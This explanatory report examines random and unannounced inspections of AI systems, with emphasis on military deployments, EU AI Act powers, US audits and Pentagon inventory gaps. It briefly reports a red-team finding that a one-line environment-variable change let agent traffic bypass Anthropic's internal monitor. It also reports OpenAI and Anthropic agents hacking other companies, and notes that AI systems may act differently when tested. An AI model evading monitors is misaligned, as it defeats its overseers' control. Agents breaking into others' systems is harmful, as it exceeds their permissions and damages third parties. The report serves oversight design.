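# Random and unannounced inspections of AI systems, with particular attention to defence

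## What random and unannounced inspections are

A random or unannounced inspection is a check that the inspected party cannot foresee, either because inspectors choose whom to inspect at random or because they give no warning. Regulators have long used such inspections, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes them as standard practice in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene. For artificial intelligence, the inspected party could be the company that develops a system, the contractor that builds it into a weapon or a planning tool, or the military unit that uses it. Military AI is especially hard to inspect because much of it runs on classified networks that most outside inspectors may not enter. As of December 2026, no published law, treaty or directive appears to subject it to randomly drawn inspections.

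### One model, reviewed once a year

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply language models to the United States Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for use on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates and that includes classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

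Suppose an outside reviewer examined this deployment once a year, on a date everyone involved had known for months. No published rule requires such a review of a military deployment, but in civilian law, the Illinois measure SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. A good deal could change between reviews.

The model itself would probably change. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a goal of "AI model parity". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains this as deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A reviewer who studied one version in January might never see the two or three that replaced it before the following January.

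The permitted uses could change too. OpenAI and the department rewrote part of their agreement within days of reaching it, adding an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and updates the classifiers itself.

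Small settings can matter as much as any of this. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that one of the flaws let a change to a single environment variable, a one-line setting, relabel an agent's traffic and route it around the monitor.

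The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) restricts some of these changes. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which the forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule applies to vendors, so the department can still change settings and uses on its own side. Approval by the government, as the customer, is also not an outside examination. The memorandum does not define a material modification, so it is unclear how the rule fits with OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards.

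OpenAI is also only one of several suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies whose products will run on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 holds data classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) observe that the number of vendors authorised on the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on 1 May without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

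### Audit, evaluation and inspection

Writers on AI oversight often use terms such as "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines both. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. A developer can do one alone, for example by running a model through a set of test questions. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, intended to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In a scheduled audit, the organisation knows the date and scope well in advance.

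An inspection is a visit or remote examination in which inspectors gather evidence themselves instead of relying on what the inspected party reports. An evaluation of the classified model might measure how often it invents facts, and an audit might compare the department's records with its rules. An inspector would log in to the network and check which version is running and which safeguards are switched on.

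The categories overlap, because an audit can include an inspection and an inspector can run an evaluation on the spot. The strength of an audit depends largely on how little it relies on the audited party's word. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where auditors could rule out material deception by it. They consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks" as systems change, which is a problem for any yearly review, however thorough.

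### Selection and notice

The designers of an inspection regime must decide how inspectors choose targets and, separately, how much warning they give. Inspectors can choose targets at random, using a draw with known probabilities. They can choose by risk, inspecting more often where a failure is more likely or would do more harm. Or they can inspect only for cause, such as an incident, a complaint or an anomaly in the data. An inspection can be scheduled, made at short notice (hours or a few days), or unannounced, so that the inspected party learns of it only when inspectors arrive or connect.

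Any method of picking can go with any amount of warning:

| How inspectors pick the target | Scheduled | Short notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Visit to a data centre on an agreed day, with a random sample of its chips (proposed) | Short-notice random inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency at nuclear fuel plants | Spot check of an AI developer on a randomly drawn date (proposed) |
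| By risk or judgement | Yearly audit of large AI developers under Illinois's SB 315 | American and Russian visits to each other's missile bases under the New START treaty, now expired | British food hygiene visits, more frequent at riskier businesses |
| For cause | Visit to OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research after a security incident in 2026 | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Competition authority's dawn raid on a suspected cartel |

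Proposals for AI tend to conflate random inspections with unannounced ones. Charnock and colleagues list "unannounced" reviews, held at the evaluator's discretion, as one possible timing for outside assessments of AI companies, and then describe them as randomised spot checks within an agreed period. But if the evaluator chooses the date on a hunch, the visit is unannounced without being random. Inspections can also be random but announced, as they would be if a defence ministry drew twenty of its two hundred AI projects by lot each January and published the list with dates.

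An announced inspection can still be random in what it checks. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), suggests that international inspectors of large data centres could check only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Even if the operator knew the date a month ahead, it would not know which racks the inspectors would open, so it would have to keep all of them in order or risk being caught.

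Notice largely stops being an issue when the inspecting body stations inspectors permanently at a site. These are called resident inspectors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant. Charnock and colleagues prefer this kind of continuous access for leading AI companies and regard intermittent reviews as a step towards it. Continuous access requires more staff, and inspectors may grow close to the people they watch.

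### What surprise is for

One purpose is to deter violations. Deterrence depends on the detection probability, which is the chance of being inspected multiplied by the chance that inspectors notice the violation. If a unit has a 20 per cent chance of being inspected in a given year, and inspectors would notice a forbidden change to its AI system 60 per cent of the time, the detection probability is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent a year. With a week's warning, the unit would have time to restore the approved settings. The chance that inspectors notice the change might then fall to 10 per cent, which would reduce the detection probability to 2 per cent.

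Randomness and lack of notice act on different parts of that product. A random draw can give every site some chance of inspection and produces no pattern to learn, whereas inspectors who choose sites themselves fall into habits. Lack of notice protects the second factor because nobody has time to hide evidence. Deterrence therefore needs an unpredictable choice of sites, which a random draw provides most dependably. It also needs lack of notice wherever a violator could hide the evidence quickly, as would often be true of software settings. A scheduled audit is enough to catch something harder to hide, such as a missing year of test records.

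Inspectors may also want to see ordinary conditions, which requires only that the visit be unannounced. Charnock and colleagues point out that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. A reviewer who arrives unexpectedly will see the site in its everyday state, even if the site was chosen for predictable reasons. Employees may still censor themselves once an evaluator is in the room, and an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

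Estimating how common violations are requires random selection. Inspections for cause target places where problems have already appeared, so they overstate the general rate. Reviews by invitation may understate it, because developers may be more willing to arrange them when they expect good results. In 2020 the Department of Defense's inspector general reported that four defence components and two contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects. For example, some systems did not enforce strong passwords or lock after a period of inactivity. The findings established that these weaknesses existed, but six organisations are too few to show how widespread they were across the department, however the auditors chose them. Inspectors can give advance notice and still get a sound estimate if the violation is hard to conceal, but a week's warning would make the estimate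 useless for anything an administrator can fix in an afternoon.

Surprise inspections also have practical drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need time to vet visitors, issue them with controlled devices and arrange supervision, and that a surprise review might force it to pause or modify a large training run. They expect companies to be less willing to accept surprise visits than planned ones. Classified networks require more vetting, although an inspectorate could clear its staff long before an inspection date is randomly chosen.

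### Who inspects whom

A government can write a right of entry into its contracts with suppliers and stop paying any supplier that refuses inspection. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it does not mention inspecting them. Smaller buyers have less leverage. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), which summarises a policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah, cites a count of 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and nineteen African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. It argues that buyers often cannot check the software that shapes targeting. Gor and Yeboah want contracts to require verification at delivery and after every update, with regional assessors so that buyers can share the cost. Suppliers would know when to expect these checks, because their own deliveries and updates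 would trigger them.

Under the OpenAI agreement, the seller also checks the buyer. OpenAI says its cloud architecture lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the agreed limits. OpenAI earns money from the contract, so its monitoring is a poor substitute for an independent inspection, but it may provide the closest continuous view that anyone outside government has of how the department uses the model.

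An independent body that inspects its own country's armed forces has no contract to cancel and depends on the law for access. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reviews military AI from outside the Pentagon. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers the office's October 2026 report on weapons and other projects with AI capabilities, including tools for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that these projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The finding seems to rest at least partly on what those officials said, which makes the office's work a review rather than an inspection in the strict sense.

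*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that laws giving oversight bodies access to secrets often withhold particular operations, especially current ones, as part of the same political bargain. If so, this is a particular problem for unannounced inspections, which are worth making because they catch a system in use. That system may well be part of an operation that the inspectors have no right to see. The paper also gives a German example in which a whole force falls outside an oversight body's remit. The parliamentary committee that oversees the three federal intelligence services has no remit over the cyber forces of the Bundeswehr, the German military.

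States that inspect each other do so under treaties, and they are usually adversaries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The parties to two-party agreements almost always send their own people. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found this in 58 of 61 such verification mechanisms. Parties to treaties with many members more often use an international body.

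A treaty may also allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of a site belonging to another party it suspects. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues propose extending this right from the Chemical Weapons Convention to computing facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the right goes unused because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful patron. They propose that anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections automatically. Random selection would also avoid this problem, because it implies no accusation.

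It is less certain what inspectors could learn on arrival. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could use neutron signatures to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts those missiles with an AI model's weights and code, which give no outward sign of what the model will do in a crisis.

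### What exists and what people have proposed

Oversight of military AI now consists of tests, reviews and audits. NSPM-11 requires testing and evaluation of AI systems and a yearly review of the guidance that governs them, but it contains no inspection scheme. Kane and Chaudhry add that it names no office responsible for assurance and allocates no money to it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so a secret inspection scheme is possible.

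Civilian AI has come somewhat closer to such inspections. METR visited Anthropic and later OpenAI, where it and Redwood Research worked on site for six days after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Both visits gave outsiders a direct look at internal systems, but with the host's agreement. Charnock and colleagues describe randomised spot checks, the closest published design to a random inspection scheme for AI developers, but they leave these checks out of their main recommendations and do not extend the idea to armed forces.

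Proposals that cover military sites are mostly about treaties. In 2021, *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outlined limited third-party software inspections to establish whether a weapon system contained AI that could control regulated functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inspectors at military production facilities as an option feasible within two to four years, with political will and the loss of privacy expected to be the main barriers. For data centres, some remote monitoring could start without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of cloud providers' billing records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now, but cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

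## Existing powers to inspect AI without notice, and the position of defence

Officials in the European Union can already inspect some AI systems without warning. Their powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and an older product safety regulation, which the Act extends to AI. Neither law lets them inspect purely military systems. American states rely on audits and disclosures that companies know about in advance, and armed forces mostly review their own AI at fixed stages of a project.

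EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which according to the law firm Cooley entered into force on 27 July. It postponed many of the duties that the Act places on developers. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies, a detailed power to enter business premises. Under the amended Act, inspection powers differ by target:

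| Target | Inspecting body | Unannounced inspection? | Power applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of high-risk AI on real people | National authority | Yes, on site or remotely | 2 August 2026 |
| Most AI systems on the EU market | National authority | Yes, on site or remotely | 2 August 2026 |
| Products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot | AI Office | Yes, remotely or at premises in the EU | 2 August 2026 |
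| The general-purpose model itself | AI Office | No, only requests with a deadline | 2 August 2026 |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national security use | None under the Act | No | Does not apply |

### Real-world tests

The Act's most explicit power to inspect without notice is in Article 60(6), which covers developers' tests of high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on the market. The Act classes uses such as screening job applicants as high-risk because errors can do serious harm. Every member state must let its market surveillance authority, which checks whether products meet EU rules, carry out "unannounced remote or on-site inspections" of these tests (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*).

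These inspectors would know where and when to look, because a developer must send the authority a plan covering the method, place and period of the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last six months and can be extended by up to six more. Developers must also register most tests in an EU database, where tests for policing and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see. An authority could therefore choose tests at random to inspect, although the Act does not require it to. The secure section is also a useful precedent for defence, because it gives inspectors a list of tests without making it public.

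If an authority has grounds to think a developer is breaking the conditions, it can suspend the test, end it or order changes. *Article 76*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authority to give its reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the decision.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left Article 60(6) unchanged but widened the range of tests it covers. It added AI in several kinds of regulated product, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests in a second group of products, which includes aircraft and now machinery. States that do so must extend the power of unannounced inspection to those tests.

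The inspection power has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much an inspector could enforce before those dates. According to the amending law, member states have also been late in setting up their authorities, so some may not yet have anyone to carry out inspections.

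### Systems already on the market

Once a system is on sale, inspectors rely mainly on the market surveillance regulation of 2019. Its consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) gives national authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections, enter any premises that a company uses for its business, and start investigations on their own initiative. The regulation was written with physical goods in mind, but under the AI Act, "product" now includes AI systems.

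Authorities may also acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An official can buy a toaster anonymously in a shop, and could presumably open an ordinary chatbot account under an assumed name and put test questions to it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that authorities may use both the sampling power and the inspection power remotely. A covert test might be the cheapest form of unannounced inspection. It would show how the product behaves towards customers, but not what the developer logs or which version its own staff are using.

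For high-risk systems, authorities can obtain documentation and the data that the developer used for training and testing. They can see source code only after a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. An inspector who arrives without notice therefore cannot expect to see the code the same day.

The 2019 regulation also gives companies a right to be heard, with at least ten working days to respond, before an authority takes a measure or decision against them. This right probably applies to what follows an inspection, such as a recall order, and not to the decision to inspect, because advance notice would defeat the purpose of an unannounced inspection. Authorities may also skip the prior hearing in urgent cases.

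### The AI Office's power of entry

The Digital Omnibus moved responsibility for some of the most widely used AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. The AI Office is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

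The new Article 75a allows the AI Office to inspect remotely or on site, using the powers of unannounced inspection in the 2019 regulation. Its officials may enter a company's premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the visit, but can do so on arrival. It must notify the national authority beforehand, which makes a leak slightly more likely.

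Three features would make these powers difficult to use for random inspections of AI laboratories. First, officials may enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. A remote inspection might reach further, but the company would have to provide a working connection to the right systems.

Courts are another obstacle to random inspections. Where national law requires a judge's permission for a search, the judge must check that the planned measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive". The judge may ask what grounds the AI Office has for suspecting an infringement and how serious the suspected infringement is. If the office had chosen the company at random, it would have no such grounds. It could argue that random selection under published rules is less arbitrary than an official's hunch. The judge is also not allowed to question whether the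 inspection is necessary, and the European Union's amending law lets the office use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. Even so, the provision on judges seems to have been written for inspections of suspected companies, so a legislator who wanted random inspections would do well to authorise them explicitly.

Lastly, the Act creates no inspection programme. It does not fix a number of inspections a year, require random selection or guarantee every company some chance of a visit. It supports deterrence by allowing inspections without notice, but leaves the chance of being inspected to the AI Office's priorities and staffing.

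### General-purpose models and the first investigations

The AI Office has weaker powers over the model underlying a chatbot than over the chatbot itself. It can request documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model through a remote connection and ask for source code. The request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer has advance notice. The Act contains no power to visit a developer's premises to inspect a model.

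An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex provides for the Commission to request this access by formal decision and sets out how outside experts may take part. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Such an evaluation could uncover dangerous abilities in a model, but it is closer to an examination than an inspection.

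The Commission is already facing a case that tests these limits. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) broke the news of an inquiry into incidents at AI laboratories. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explained that AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. The victims included the AI platform Hugging Face. By early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. In the publicly known part of the inquiry, the Commission has so far used correspondence rather than site visits.

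Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. If the exemption applies, the inspectors' powers would be weakest inside the laboratory, where an inspection might catch a problem before release.

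### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Digital Omnibus changed many other parts of the Act but left this exclusion intact.

Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one model to hospitals and to an army remains subject to the Act for the hospital product. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, add that a system is covered if it serves both excluded and civilian purposes, or if someone later puts a military system to civilian use. The Act therefore partly covers defence-linked AI built on commercial models. The AI Office could evaluate the commercial model and might find a flaw that the military version shares. But it could not inspect the military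 deployment to see which safeguards are switched on or what the forces use it for, which are the things most likely to differ from the civilian product.

Since EU law leaves national security to the member states, any surprise inspection of European military AI would need a basis in national law or a treaty.

### Audits, testing and embedded assessors in the United States

The yearly outside audit under Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest requirement in American state law, but the developer chooses the auditor and can prepare for the visit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027,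 is similar and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to admit inspectors routinely. State prosecutors can investigate suspected violations, but this is at most inspection for cause.

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. Its staff can look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that the developer might have missed. But the developer supplies the model, so it knows when the test is coming, and it can decline to take part.

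Since October 2026, the leading companies have gone further than the law requires by admitting embedded assessors, who work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic announced that month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

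The right to publish matters as much as access, since a finding that the company can suppress will not deter anyone. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are considerably better than those of an ordinary consultant, who may have to keep everything secret. They are weaker than a regulator's, because the company decides what counts as confidential and chose to enter the arrangement.

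Embedded assessors might see more of a company's ordinary conduct than a yearly auditor would, but they probably would not have access to classified work. To follow a model onto a military network, they would need security clearances and the military's consent, which the company cannot give on its behalf.

### China's random checks

China has the most developed general policy of random inspection. Since 2015 the State Council, the country's cabinet, has promoted "double random" checks, in which a regulator picks both the company and the inspectors at random and then publishes the results. Picking the inspectors at random is meant to reduce corruption, because a company cannot cultivate an inspector it cannot identify in advance. Chinese regulators have used the method widely to check ordinary businesses.

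China does not seem to have a distinct double-random inspection regime for AI. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI allow regulators to inspect services and oblige providers to explain their training data and algorithms. The measures do not specify how regulators should choose whom to inspect, or mention random selection. A local office could include an AI company in a general double-random draw, but inspectors might only check its registration papers. The measures apply to services for the public, so regulators cannot use them to inspect military systems.

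### Review inside defence ministries

Defence ministries do review their AI. The best-known US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance because it has learned from new data.

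This review cannot be unannounced, because the project team submits the weapon for approval. The directive also exempts several types of weapon from senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive would not normally cover a language model that helps staff plan an operation, because such a model is not a weapon.

Operational testing is more demanding. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions, can demand records and send observers, and reports to Congress before full-scale production. But a trial needs troops, ranges and equipment, so everyone involved knows the date in advance. Trials also take place only before the system is widely used.

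The inspectors general are better placed to arrive unannounced. The Pentagon's inspector general has broad legal rights to records and does not need the permission of the office under review, although staff usually announce audits in advance. The defence secretary can block an audit that would expose sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then receive an explanation. The army and the air force also have their own inspectors, who answer to the service whose units they inspect. Both services' regulations already allow no-notice inspections of units, and the air force has used them for units that handle nuclear weapons. In principle, an air force inspector could arrive at a squadron without notice and ask which version of a planning tool it is running. There is no public sign of a regular programme that does this for AI, and few inspectors' offices have had reason to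 develop the technical skills it would require.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence policy published in November 2024. It tells defence organisations how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI and requires them to assess risks throughout a system's life. Each organisation must have a senior officer responsible for this. As in the American directive, the timing of reviews depends on the project's progress. JSP 936 does not appear to set up an inspectorate that could visit a unit without warning. Because it is internal policy, the ministry could add one without an act of parliament.

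### Inspection by contract

A contract can give inspectors a right of entry when the law does not. A standard clause in American government supply contracts lets the government inspect and test the supplies wherever and whenever practicable, including during manufacture. The clause does not require advance notice, but inspectors must not unduly delay the work. Another common clause allows officials to examine the contractor's records.

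It is uncertain how well these clauses would work for AI. They suit a factory that makes shells, where an official can take one off the line to inspect it. They do not specify whether "supplies" would include a training run, a safety classifier or the logs of a model that serves thousands of other customers. The government's rights are also narrower under its standard terms for commercial products. Many defence AI projects use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements mostly exempt from the usual purchasing rules. OpenAI's first Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million, was one of these. The parties must then negotiate inspection rights, and a department in a hurry may not insist on them. A useful clause would name the systems, logs and settings that inspectors can see, allow visits without notice, and bind subcontractors such as cloud providers.

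All of these rights let the customer inspect the supplier. In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how little a supplier may be able to see of how the customer uses its product. Anthropic had provided its model Claude for classified work, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not have a say in military decisions. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

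One of the government's concerns was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it could not, because once Claude was running in a classified environment, the company's staff could not log in, see what users typed, shut the model down, or update it without the government's approval. This was a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it also meant that Anthropic had no independent way to check whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits the two sides were fighting over. Its restrictions depended on Claude refusing some requests, on the Pentagon's good faith, and on whatever staff heard from people with access.

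OpenAI's cloud arrangement lets it see more, but the dispute suggests a weakness that better technology would not fix. A supplier that discovers a violation has to confront a very large customer, which can cancel the contract and has already shown that it may do more.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's main objection to further checks is that they would slow it down. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 presents military AI as a race and argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned systems (ones that do not always do what their users intend). The strategy treats lengthy testing and approvals as barriers and sets up a process for waiving requirements that are not fixed in law. The objection has some merit. A flawed tool that warns of incoming drones may save more lives than a better one that arrives two years later. Software also improves through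 use, and approval procedures designed for aircraft suit it poorly.

Critics reply that the department has sped up deployment while cutting its capacity to notice failures. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the operational testing office to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. Kane and Chaudhry likewise criticised the growth in vendors on classified networks without a matching growth in evaluators. The Government Accountability Office also found that AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

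The need for speed is a much stronger argument against approval before deployment than against inspection afterwards. An approval process delays every system, while a random inspection leaves the system in use and takes up time only for the units selected. If the Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of release, it will have less time for testing beforehand, and checks on systems in use will matter more. Unannounced visits do cause some disruption, especially to a unit in the middle of an operation, so a commander would need the right to postpone one. That right would need limits, because a unit with something to hide could falsely claim to be busy.

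## Which systems to inspect

Inspectors can select systems at random only from a list, called the inventory. A system missing from the inventory has no chance of being inspected, so even skilled inspectors will not detect anything wrong with it. The Pentagon has been collecting lists of its AI projects since 2018 and still lacks a complete one.

Gaps in the inventory do more damage in a random scheme than in ordinary auditing. An auditor who follows a tip can inspect a system that nobody registered, but a random draw can only select registered systems. Once units know that inspectors draw from the inventory, leaving a system out also becomes the easiest way to avoid a visit.

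### Gaps in the Pentagon's inventory

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI. The White House budget office sets the rules for these lists, and its April 2025 rules exempted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The lists from other agencies have not always been accurate. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 23 civilian agencies, 20 of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and GAO told 15 to correct their lists. Outsiders can at least check these lists because they are published.

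In 2019 the Pentagon's auditors tried to count its AI projects. They asked 23 parts of the department what projects they had, and compared the answers with a list that the department's cost-assessment office had begun a year earlier. That list included projects that had already ended (DoD Inspector General, *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data*, 2020).

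The auditors also found that officials disagreed about what AI was. One office defined it as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which is broad enough that it could cover a spreadsheet. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager said it was not an AI project because the missiles followed predefined flight formations. Under a random inspection scheme for AI systems, inspectors could select the missile project only if it was classified as AI.

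The auditors wanted a standard definition of AI. RAND, a research organisation that had studied the same problem, doubted that this would help the department identify its AI investments, because the technology changes too quickly. An inspectorate could avoid much of this argument by listing functions instead. Any software that identifies targets, recommends attacks or steers a weapon would go into the inventory, whether or not its owner called it AI.

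The department agreed to create a central repository of projects, but progress has been slow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the inventory still left out classified activities, which outsiders are least likely to learn about in any other way. GAO recommended a roadmap for completing the inventory and closed the recommendation when the department produced one, so the closure does not show that the inventory is complete. In February 2026, officials counted 378 AI use cases from the data available to them and said the real total was probably higher.

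The department's first inventory, in 2021, listed at least 685 projects. The 2026 figure is lower, probably because the department changed what it was counting. A use case is a specific situation in which someone employs AI, so a single project might have several use cases or, if it is still in the laboratory, none. The Pentagon's use of AI is unlikely to have fallen, since Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported a steep rise, although adoption was still below 50 per cent.

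The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who collects these figures, also leads the department's adoption of AI. Since August 2025 this officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. An office that promotes adoption may be good at finding promising projects, but it has little reason to look for projects whose owners want to avoid notice. An inspectorate would need the right to add entries of its own.

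### Britain's answer on policy documents

The public evidence from Britain is narrower. In answer to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence said that it does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and that it leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The answer concerns office work, so it does not establish whether the ministry has an inventory of AI in weapons, targeting or intelligence.

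The UK Ministry of Defence has a policy framework for AI, but an inspector could not use it to find out where the ministry's AI systems are. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) lists five ethical principles, the more detailed directives in JSP 936, and an ethics panel that has offered advice and scrutiny since 2021.

### Estimating what is missing

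Inspectors could estimate how many AI systems an inventory misses by picking some military units at random, looking for every AI system in use there, and comparing the results with the inventory. Suppose they found 40 systems, of which 30 were listed. The inventory would then cover about 75 per cent of systems, so if it listed 378, the true total would be about 504 (378 ÷ 0.75).

This estimate assumes that the units are typical and that inspectors find unlisted systems as easily as listed ones. Some owners would have hidden their unlisted systems, so inspectors would probably miss more of these, and the true total would be higher. Purchase records, cloud bills and network logs could reveal other systems without a visit. The department could also make failure to register a system a separate violation, which would give commanders a reason to list systems when in doubt.

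### GAO's ten cases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, provides the best recent evidence on how the Pentagon manages individual systems. GAO selected ten parts of the department and surveyed each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The cases included automatic target recognition, a tool to counter camouflage, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own.

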